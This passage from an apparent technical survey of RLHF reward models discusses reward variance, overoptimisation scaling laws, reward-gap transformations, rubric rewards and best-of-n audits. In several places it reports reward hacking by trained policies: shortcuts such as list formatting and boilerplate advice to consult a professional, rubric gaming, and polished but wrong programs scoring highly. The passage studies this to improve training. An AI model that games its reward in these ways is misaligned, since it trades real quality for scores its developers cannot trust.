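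A second theorem compares how long a tabular policy takes to gain $\gamma$ in true reward under two reward models, given a response $y^*$ whose true reward exceeds the policy's current average by more than $\gamma$. The first reward model orders all responses perfectly, but its scores all lie between 0 and $1/T$. Training with it takes time at least proportional to $T$, which can be as large as we like. The second gives $y^*$ a score of 1 and every other response a very low score, and it ranks correctly only pairs that include $y^*$. Training with this model takes time at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y^*)$.

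So training can be slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an almost completely inaccurate one, and a more general version of the theorem covers nearly any two levels of accuracy. But the time limit for the inaccurate model depends on $1/\pi_0(y^*)$, which can also be very large for real text. A particular 100-token answer might have a probability of $10^{-40}$, which would make $1/\pi_0(y^*)$ equal to $10^{40}$. The theorem shows that accuracy alone can't determine training speed, but it doesn't show that inaccurate reward models usually work well.

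Reward variance depends on what the policy writes, so the best reward model can differ between policies. For example, a reward model might give one excellent response a score of 1 and every other response −1. A policy that already writes the excellent response fairly often will improve quickly, but one that almost never writes it will improve slowly because nearly all its responses score −1.

Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the starting policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in learned reward, but it didn't produce the highest true reward.

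### Six reward models for one policy

In their main experiment, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, to define the true reward. They used 80% of their UltraFeedback training data for reward models and the prompts from the other 20% for policy training.

Five of the reward models differed only in the source of their training pairs. The team replaced UltraFeedback's responses with on-policy pairs, sampled from the initial policy, for between 0% and 100% of the prompts, depending on the model. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. The sixth model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy-training prompts. This keeps the order of the responses, so accuracy stays at 100%, but it almost eliminates the reward gaps on those prompts.

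| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy (%) | Off-policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Before measuring variance, the team rescaled each model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 over all responses to all prompts. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total spread that lies between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM this share is only 26%. The rest is between prompts, where it can't help the policy choose one response over another.

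The five trained models rank in nearly opposite orders on off-policy and on-policy accuracy. A benchmark built from other models' responses would favour the reward model trained without on-policy pairs, which got 76.2% of UltraFeedback's pairs right. But policy training uses scores only for the policy's own responses, and on those this reward model's accuracy was 58.7%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy and low on-policy accuracy gave poor results and tended to cause overoptimisation.

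Policy training used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. With two samples per prompt, the gap between their scores set the size of the update. The analysis then tested how well each property of the six reward models predicted the true reward gained after one epoch, by which point the policy had seen about half of the training prompts. The experiment was repeated in four other settings with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B.

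| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

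The entries are Pearson correlations with the gain in true reward. The combined measure is a simple average of the reward variance and the accuracy on both kinds of pairs. It predicted the gain better than variance alone in every setting, though barely in the last one. In that setting, the five trained reward models had similar variances (0.69 to 0.76), so variance could predict little.

The compressed model strongly influences these correlations. It combines perfect accuracy with slow improvement, which lowers the correlations for accuracy, and Razin and colleagues note that these need not be negative for other sets of reward models. Without the compressed model, the main experiment couldn't distinguish variance from on-policy accuracy, because the two have a correlation above 0.99 among the five trained models and would predict the gain about equally well. The experiment's evidence that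 variance matters separately from accuracy therefore comes mostly from one artificial reward model.

Compressing the reward gaps on half the prompts is also close to removing those prompts from training, which would itself slow improvement. In addition, the optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so it largely cancels the uniform reduction in gradients that the theorem describes. The differences between runs probably came from less uniform effects, such as how gaps were distributed across prompts and how large they were compared with the KL penalty.

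The run with different rescaling fits this explanation. The team rescaled the scores so that every reward model started with the same average variance, but the original variances still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in learned reward.

For the first couple of epochs, some of the trained reward models raised true reward faster than ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM defined the true reward. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained with the more accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy. A less accurate model with wide reward gaps may therefore be better for short runs, and a more accurate model for long runs or runs with a strict limit on KL divergence.

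Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so the compressed model would be just as good as ArmoRM there. Small learned gaps don't flatten DPO's objective either, because its error factor is 0.5 at a gap of zero. Reward variance therefore can't directly explain the difference between Chittepu and colleagues' two samplers.

### Wide gaps can be wrong

A reward model can have high variance because it recognises real differences in quality or because its scores are noisy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of learned reward brings an expected gain in true reward of

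$$\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the noise in a learned reward has three times the variance of the true reward, a response that scores one point higher has only 0.25 points more true reward on average. The noise increases reward variance, so the learned reward may rise quickly, but most of the rise comes from noise.

Noise of this kind would only slow the rise in true reward. In practice, true reward eventually falls, as in the run that produced Stiennon and colleagues' garbled gymnastics summary, so there must be other kinds of error. Overoptimisation had been familiar for some time, but human labels were too expensive for anyone to measure it in detail.

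Gao and colleagues avoided that cost with a reference reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of the smaller models and tracked the reference score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the reference score $R$ well:

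$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

In both formulas, $a$ describes the early improvement and $b$ the growing harm from optimising against an imperfect reward, but their values differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ worked for reward models of every size, and only $b$ varied. The reference score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, so a small change in $b$ moves the peak a lot. If $a/b$ is 2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 7. If $b$ is a third smaller, it comes at about 55. Larger reward models and more data gave higher reference scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance.

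There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss performed equally well under best-of-n sampling, regardless of their size or how much training data they had. Average performance on held-out pairs may therefore be a useful guide when reward models differ only in scale. Razin and colleagues' reward models differed in the source of their pairs and the size of their reward gaps, which may be why accuracy predicted so little.

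DPO can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

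### Changing the gaps but not the order

Any increasing transformation of the scores for a prompt leaves accuracy unchanged, so a developer can adjust the gaps after training the reward model. The simplest option is to multiply every score by the same number, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this didn't change their results. They point out that when reward variance is low, noise may dominate gradient estimates made from a few samples, and a larger multiplier amplifies the noise along with the signal.

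**Normalising within each prompt.** GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used alternative to RLOO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardises their scores:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

By this formula, multiplying all the scores for one prompt by 0.001 has no effect, so GRPO should cancel the compression in Razin and colleagues' sixth reward model. But the formula also removes useful information about preference strength. Two responses with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 get values of −1 and 1, and so do two with scores of 0 and 10. A prompt with two equally good answers therefore gets as large an update as one with a good answer and a dangerous one.

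In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) replace the reward scores in a group with new ones that have the highest possible variance, while keeping the average, the allowed range and the order the same. They report that this made GRPO training more efficient.

The solution always gives the best responses the maximum score, the worst the minimum, and any that remain a single shared value in between. If four equally likely responses have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The variance nearly triples, from 0.085 to 0.25. But the gap between the middle two responses grows from 0.2 to 1, while the larger gap of 0.3 between the top two disappears. No pair is reversed, but some preferences can become ties, and a weak preference can end up with the largest possible gap.

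*ReDit* (2025) raises the variance of the rewards by adding random noise to them, and reports faster training and better models. Zero-mean noise doesn't change the average score of any response, so it can't make the underlying objective less flat. If the method helps, it must be for another reason, such as an interaction with the normalisation or more exploration.

A developer can also leave the reward model's scores unchanged and train more often on prompts whose responses receive more varied scores. *MMR1* (2025), which describes a model for reasoning about images and text, takes this approach and proves that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient step has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance. However, a prompt can have high variance because the reward model's scores for its responses are noisy.

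**Flattening the top.** The transformation $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ from Wang and colleagues shrinks some gaps on purpose. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a similar method called Preference As Reward, which uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ averaged over several reference responses. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to a reference response. The two transformations treat poor responses very differently. The table gives the factor by which each one multiplies a small gap:

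| Score relative to the reference | Original reward | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The log-sigmoid keeps reward gaps among poor responses and shrinks those among good ones, where the reward model may be unable to distinguish between responses. The sigmoid shrinks gaps at both ends, so a policy trained with it gains little reward for turning a terrible response into a merely bad one, although that might be a large improvement.

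Wang and colleagues compared policies trained on the original rewards with policies trained on log-sigmoid rewards, at about the same KL divergence. The policies trained on log-sigmoid rewards produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two shortcuts that raised the learned reward. The transformation therefore seems to have improved the text, even though it lowers reward variance among good responses. The quality of the text probably depends on wide reward gaps where the reward model is reliable, rather than on the highest overall variance.

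Performance got worse when the team used zero as the reference score for every prompt, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed meaning. Subtracting a reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, since it leaves every gap unchanged.

Transformations can change the order of responses when developers add several rewards together. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both answers have the same total original reward. After the log-sigmoid transformation, the balanced answer scores higher, and policy training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by about 1.8. When rewards are added this way, the transformation can also affect accuracy and best-of-n.

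Reward gaps also change during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that late in training, a policy's responses to a prompt become more alike and the reward model often gives them nearly identical scores. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's internal representations and updates a small part of the reward model at every step. The update treats the highest- and lowest-scored responses in each group as a preference pair and adds a term that encourages more distinct scores within the group.

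Adding R2M to RLOO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or 2.9 to 6.1 points after correcting for length. R2M changes several things at once, so wider reward gaps may not be the reason. Its extra term standardises the scores first, so multiplying every gap by the same factor wouldn't affect it. The term favours making one response stand out from the others. The reward model also supplies its own labels for the updates, so if it ranks the worst response above the best, an update could widen the gap in the wrong direction.

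### KL strength and early stopping

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and limit how far the policy moves. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the size of the learned gaps, so the same $\beta$ can act as a stronger KL penalty with one reward model than with another. Wang and colleagues needed a smaller penalty with the transformed rewards to reach the same KL divergence as with the original ones.

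In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, adding a penalty raised the learned reward but didn't change the reference score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that already limits how much the policy changes at each step.

Even if the penalty mostly determines how far training goes, the developer still has to decide where to stop. The learned reward is not a reliable guide, because it can keep rising after true quality has peaked. A fixed KL limit isn't reliable across methods either, because reinforcement learning requires much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A safer approach is to save the policy at intervals and compare its outputs using human judges or a reward model not used in training.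 Each reward model should have its own stopping point, since the reward model that produces the best policy after one epoch may not do so after six.

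## When small differences between good answers matter most

Once a policy stops writing bad answers, its reward model has only good answers to compare. These mostly differ by small amounts, so a reward model that learned from strong preferences but little from weak ones may no longer help much.

Suppose a policy writes bad answers 40% of the time, great ones 30% and excellent ones 30%, with true rewards of 0, 5 and 6. Model A always scores bad answers below the others but orders great and excellent answers at random. Model B orders great and excellent answers correctly 90% of the time but scores a bad answer below a better one only 85% of the time. On random pairs of answers that differ in quality, both models are about 86% accurate.

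Without selection, the average true reward is 3.3. Picking the higher-scored of two samples raises it to 4.62 with model A and 4.30 with model B. If training then removes the bad answers and leaves equal shares of great and excellent ones, the average without selection is 5.5. Selecting with A leaves it at 5.5 for any number of samples, while selecting from two samples with B raises it to 5.7. Neither model has changed, but A's accuracy on the policy's answers has dropped to 50% and B's has risen to 90%.

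Further training with A could also do harm. A still gives good answers different scores, so the policy shifts towards whichever score higher, and its KL divergence grows without any gain in quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls this oversensitivity, and argues that reward variance helps when it comes from real differences in quality and hurts when it comes from equally good answers. High benchmark accuracy doesn't rule out oversensitivity. The best models now agree with 94% of the labels on RewardBench, but these labels only test whether a model can tell better answers from worse ones.

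Researchers at Anthropic noticed early on that good answers are harder to rank. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested their reward models on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggested three causes: telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the training data contained few very good answers, and two high-scoring answers usually have closer scores than two random ones. The last cause would lower accuracy even if the models judged good and bad answers equally well, so the result doesn't show how much worse they are at judging good ones.

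In another experiment, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies on one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the one used for training gave higher scores. The team expected diminishing returns once a policy scored well, which was one reason they kept collecting comparisons of the latest policies' answers, roughly every week.

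### Errors near the top of the reward scale

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the effect of a reward model's errors depends on where they occur. It assumes that the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a response's true reward equals the share of the starting policy's responses that it beats. A function $f$ maps each true reward to a learned reward. $f$ may put responses in the wrong order, but the learned rewards must also be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

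The exponential formula for the optimal policy weights each response by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is its learned reward. Since the learned rewards start out evenly spread, the trained policy's responses have a density $q(u)$ proportional to that weight. Averaging their true rewards, $f^{-1}(u)$, gives the policy's win rate over the starting policy:

$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 q(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad q(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

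The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$ and the spread of the learned rewards, so it is the same for every $f$. The theorem therefore compares reward models at equal KL divergence.

The exponential gives most of the weight to responses with high learned rewards. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, 63% of the policy's output comes from the top tenth of learned rewards and only 0.7% from the bottom half. Mistakes in ranking low-scoring responses therefore hardly matter.

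Zhang and colleagues computed the win rate for reward models that reverse the order of either the best or the worst responses. If a reward model ranks the best responses in the wrong order, the win rate can look acceptable at a small KL divergence but falls as the divergence grows. If it ranks only the top 10% in the right order, the win rate still approaches the optimum at a moderate KL divergence. The table applies their formula to both cases, and to a reward model that swaps the best tenth of responses with the worst tenth.

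| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Correct order (%) | Worst 90% reversed (%) | Best 10% reversed (%) | Best and worst 10% swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 89.0 | 33.1 |
| 0.033 | 2.4 | 96.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 91.0 | 9.0 |

At a KL divergence of 1.3, a reward model that reverses only the order of the top tenth of answers does much better than one that orders only the top tenth correctly. The two do equally well at about 2.4, and beyond that the order within the top tenth matters more. This fits the idea that small differences between good answers become important late in training.

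However, reversing the order of the top tenth can never lower the win rate by more than ten points, because even the worst response in it beats 90% of the starting policy's responses. The win rate collapses only if the errors cover a wider range. If the reward model reverses the whole top half, the win rate peaks at about 63% and then falls towards 50%.

The last column shows a much more damaging error, in which terrible responses get the highest scores. This error also occurs at high learned reward, but it misranks strong pairs. In an example from Bai and colleagues, one answer to a question about how American presidential elections work admitted ignorance, while another gave a fluent explanation with subtle errors, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). Their reward models strongly preferred the second. So the theorem is a good argument for checking what a reward model scores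 highly, but a weaker one for concentrating on small gaps.

The even spread of true rewards is also a strong assumption. It makes moving from the 90th to the 100th percentile worth exactly as much as moving from the 10th to the 20th. If the starting policy's best answers are nearly interchangeable and its worst are dangerous, the theorem overstates how much the ranking of the best answers matters to users. And because $f$ depends only on the true reward, equally good responses always get equal scores, so the theorem doesn't cover oversensitivity, where a real reward model can give them different scores.

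### Rubrics for excellent answers

A reward model can't easily learn what separates excellent answers from great ones if the policy rarely produces either. Stronger models can supply such answers, but a reward model trained on them may learn their superficial features.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4.1, then used each to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open language model. When the pairs came from the policy itself, the trained policy beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, 26.8% of the time. When they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 22.4% of the time. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, stayed at about 0.303. The team suspects that the extra pairs taught the reward model to favour answers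 the judge prefers, without making the answers medically better.

Their alternative is a rubric for each prompt, a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight those criteria carry. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, then revises it to distinguish between two answers from stronger models. In the iterative version, each round scores a pool of answers with the current rubric and uses the top two for the next revision, so the comparisons move towards the best answers.

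In one prompt, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc, and the task is to give the likely diagnosis. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. Only one mentioned the urgent scan needed to confirm the diagnosis. On the revised rubric, which included the scan, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

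The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on about 5,000 prompts per domain, except finance, which had about 1,150. GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged the final answers against Qwen3-8B's. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and "diverse" pairs from a pool of 16 leading models. The first three number columns below show win rates, using the team's hand-filtered prompts for the general domain. The last two show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of answers written by Qwen3-8B (stronger) and by the untrained policy (weaker).

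| Rubric | General (%) | Health (%) | Finance (%) | Accuracy, stronger answers (%) | Accuracy, weaker answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| 1 good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| 1 great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

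Accuracy on stronger answers can fall below 50% because ties count as errors, and rubrics often produce ties.

The second and third rows are the most informative because both rubrics were revised once. Using a great pair instead of a good one raised accuracy on stronger answers by 3.6 points and lowered it on weaker answers by 1.2, and the policy did better in all three domains. This fits the theorem, although on 1,000 prompts the 1.2-point drop could easily be chance. Good pairs more often led GPT-4.1 to correct errors in the rubric or add penalties, while great pairs more often led it to break criteria into parts or require stronger evidence.

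The last two rows are harder to interpret. Their rubrics were revised four times, and the experiment did not test four good pairs, so some of the gain may come from the number of revisions. The diverse rubrics also produced the best policies, even though they were slightly less accurate on stronger answers than the rubrics from four great pairs. They were more accurate on weaker answers, and the policies may have benefited from that rather than from accuracy on stronger answers.

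Some of the improvement may come from access to strong answers. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per prompt gave a win rate of 35.9% on the general prompts, nearly as high as with the rubrics from one great pair. But in finance, imitation reached only 26.0%, well below the win rate with any of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The team chose this setup to avoid disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge, but it means the win rates may partly reflect GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench score, which rose from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse ones, is better evidence of a real gain.

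In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics from a single pair peaked early and then got worse. Overoptimisation began much later with the iteratively refined, diverse rubrics. However, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even with a strong checker, training on medical and science tasks made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and their overall quality fell when judged without a rubric. A rubric that keeps adding things to mention could make this worse.

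### What best-of-n selects

Best-of-n depends even more visibly on the top of a reward model's ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write $Q(u)$ for the average true reward of responses at score percentile $u$, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. The highest of $n$ random percentiles has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the average true reward of the selected response is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

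More samples can make the result worse only if $Q$ falls somewhere as the score rises. How many samples it takes for this to happen depends on where the fall begins. With 64 samples, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. A flaw limited to that range has little effect with five samples but a large one with several hundred.

The shape of the curve depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. If the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, larger $n$ keeps helping. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores eventually become unrelated to quality, and best-of-n falls back to the level of a random choice. If the errors are largest for bad responses, best-of-n can do worse than a random choice, because a very high score is then more likely to come from an overrated bad response than from a good one. In one simulation with errors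 like these, the reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet selection still got worse once $n$ passed 32.

Gui and colleagues turn this into an audit, which requires a set of responses whose true quality is known. The audit measures the tail excess, the average quality of the highest-scored responses minus the average quality of all responses to the same prompts. The developer splits the prompts in half. If the tail excess is negative on the first half, the developer uses that half to choose a smaller $n$ for best-of-$n$ and the second half to check whether the change helps. Like best-of-$n$, the audit uses the scores only to rank responses.

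The team applied the audit to public data covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. They tested 13 reward models on each of the five tasks, for 65 combinations, and defined the tail as the four highest-scored responses. The tail excess was negative in only six combinations, all in programming. In four of those six, the best $n$ was 1, so any selection by the reward model made the programs worse on average. Correctness fell by as much as 17.1 percentage points from $n=1$ to $n=32$.

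Capping $n$ raised correctness by 9.2 points in these six combinations and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. A softer rule, which only makes high-ranked responses more likely to be selected, did about as well.

Ordinary accuracy would have found most of these problems too. In the six bad combinations, the reward models ordered only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly. Given one random case where a cap reliably helped and one where it didn't, tail excess can be used to tell which is which 98.3% of the time and accuracy 97.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The simulations show that a reward model can have good accuracy and a bad tail, but the real data contain no clear example.

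These results also provide little evidence about small gaps in quality, because each response in the data is either correct or incorrect. The harmful errors were wrong programs that scored above right ones, which is a large difference in quality. The wrong programs at the top looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include explanatory text. So the study supports the claim that errors at the top of the ranking matter, but not that reward models should learn finer distinctions between good answers.

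The audit's result also depends on the policy, so a reward model that passes with one policy could fail with another. The programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were 13.0 points more likely than average to be correct when Llama 3 had written them, but 12.7 points less likely when Claude 3 Haiku had.

### Noise or a real difference

The argument for strong preferences concerns the gap in quality between two answers, while the argument for accuracy at the top concerns pairs of good answers. Two polished programs can be far apart in quality if only one works, and two useless answers can be close. The two arguments conflict only over pairs of good answers that are close in quality.

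Some of those pairs contain no real difference. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the example of two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". A standard method scored them 7.719 and 7.469, treated them as a preference pair because they were the highest and lowest in their group, and trained the reward model to widen the gap. The reward model can do that only by learning something about the wording, which would add noise. The two medical answers were also tied at first, but one left out an urgent scan, so training on that pair could teach the reward model something a patient would care about.

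A fixed dataset mixes these two kinds of pairs with near-ties between bad answers. Random sampling in DPO-PoP avoids training on most weak preferences, so it probably discards useful distinctions along with the noise. That trade-off may be worth making while the policy still makes large mistakes.

The trade-off should get worse as the policy improves. In the opening example, pairs of one great and one excellent answer initially make up 27% of the pairs that differ in quality, and all of them once the bad answers are gone. *Llama 2* (2023) reports a similar shift in the more than one million comparisons Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. The share of pairs that annotators called negligibly different or were unsure about rose sharply as better models wrote the responses. This shows that close pairs become more common, but annotators may have been unsure because the answers were equally good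 or because they couldn't see a real difference.

Rubrics become less useful in the same way. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that as the policy improves, more of its responses meet every criterion of a fixed rubric, which leaves GRPO fewer score differences to train on. *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write video scripts, continued training from each of three checkpoints for 20 steps with either the original rubric or a revised one, using the same data in the same order. The revised rubric led to better scripts from all three checkpoints. This is the most direct evidence that a policy needs different distinctions at different stages, although it comes from short runs with rubrics, not preference pairs.

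None of these experiments changed the emphasis on weak preference pairs partway through training, so it is still an inference that developers should start with strong preferences and move to weak ones as the policy improves. The stage of training also doesn't explain why Chittepu and colleagues did better with strong pairs while Zhang and colleagues did better with comparisons of great answers, because both started from fairly weak policies. The untrained Qwen3-8B-Base beat Qwen3-8B on only 5.2% of the general prompts.

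The amount of information the comparison records is a more likely explanation. A criterion specifies what makes one answer better, so it can carry over to answers in a different style. With only a preference label, the reward model has to infer the reason, and when the answers are close, many superficial features fit the label equally well. The poor results of the Bradley-Terry model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers are consistent with this explanation, but those answers also differed from the policy's own, so closeness may not have been the cause.

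UltraFeedback's scores would allow a more direct test. Researchers could split its weak pairs by the average score of the two answers, then train one policy on the pairs of good answers and another on the pairs of bad ones, adding the same strong pairs to both training sets. If weak preferences are mostly noise, both policies should write worse than one trained on the strong pairs alone. If small differences between good answers are useful, the policy trained on good answers should write better than the one trained on bad answers, and its advantage should grow as training continues.

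## Measuring accuracy, generation and the link between them

A test like that would have to measure both reward models and policies, and the choice of measures can change the answer. A reward model's accuracy can be measured in one pass over a fixed set of preference pairs, but measuring how well a policy writes after training with that reward model requires a training run and a judge. Developers would therefore like an offline measure, one computed before any policy training, that predicts how well the policy will write. They usually use overall accuracy, but there are several alternatives.

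### What one accuracy figure hides

The simplest alternative is to split the test pairs into bands by true gap. If $g_i$ is the true gap of pair $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the model ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise, accuracy on the band from $a$ to $b$ is

$$A(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[a \le g_i < b]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a \le g_i < b]}$$

This requires a reference score for every response and enough pairs in each band. With 100 pairs in a band, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six points.

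Lower cumulative accuracy at a threshold $t$ covers all pairs with a true gap of at most $t$, and upper cumulative accuracy covers those with a gap of at least $t$. Chittepu and colleagues' test sets with increasingly large gaps trace an upper curve. Cumulative groups are larger than separate bands, so their curves are smoother, but they make it harder to locate a problem. For example, a drop in accuracy on medium-strength pairs also lowers the upper curve at every smaller threshold.

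Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the learned gaps, even within a band. Pearson's correlation between true gaps $g_i$ and learned gaps $\Delta_i$ does:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2\,\sum_i(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)^2}}$$

Spearman's correlation uses the same formula with each gap replaced by its rank. Adding a constant to every learned gap changes neither correlation, so a high correlation can hide serious errors. If three pairs have true gaps of 1, 2 and 3 and learned gaps of −3, −2 and −1, both correlations are 1, but the model ranks every pair backwards. Multiplying every learned gap by 10 doesn't change the correlations either, although it would change a policy trained with a KL penalty.

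Calibration compares a reward model's confidence with how often it is right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its confidence in its own ranking of a pair is $\sigma(|\Delta_i|)$. To compute the expected calibration error, we sort the pairs into bins by the size of the learned gap and average the difference between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

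where bin $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ pairs. A low error doesn't mean that the model has learned preference strength. A model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly and gives every pair a learned gap of 1.1 is almost perfectly calibrated, but its gaps don't distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

*ResponseRank* introduces a measure for this purpose, the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It draws two responses $X$ and $X'$ at random and correlates the sizes of the true and learned gaps, without their signs:

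$$\text{PDC} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\;|\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big)$$

where $u$ is the true reward and $\hat u$ the learned one. To check that the measure separates gap size from ranking, the paper starts with perfect predictions for 1,000 artificial items and then damages them in two ways. Flipping the signs of the predicted gaps leaves the PDC at 1, while shuffling their sizes brings it down to about 0. Calibration error gets worse in both cases, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of damage.

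The PDC also requires true rewards. For real data, *ResponseRank* suggests training a Bradley-Terry model on the whole dataset and treating its scores as the true rewards when testing models trained on smaller subsets. This shows how much a method learns from limited data. But if the labels favour long answers, those scores will too, and a model can get a high PDC by learning the same bias.

Six invented pairs show how much these measures can differ. Models C and D each rank four pairs correctly:

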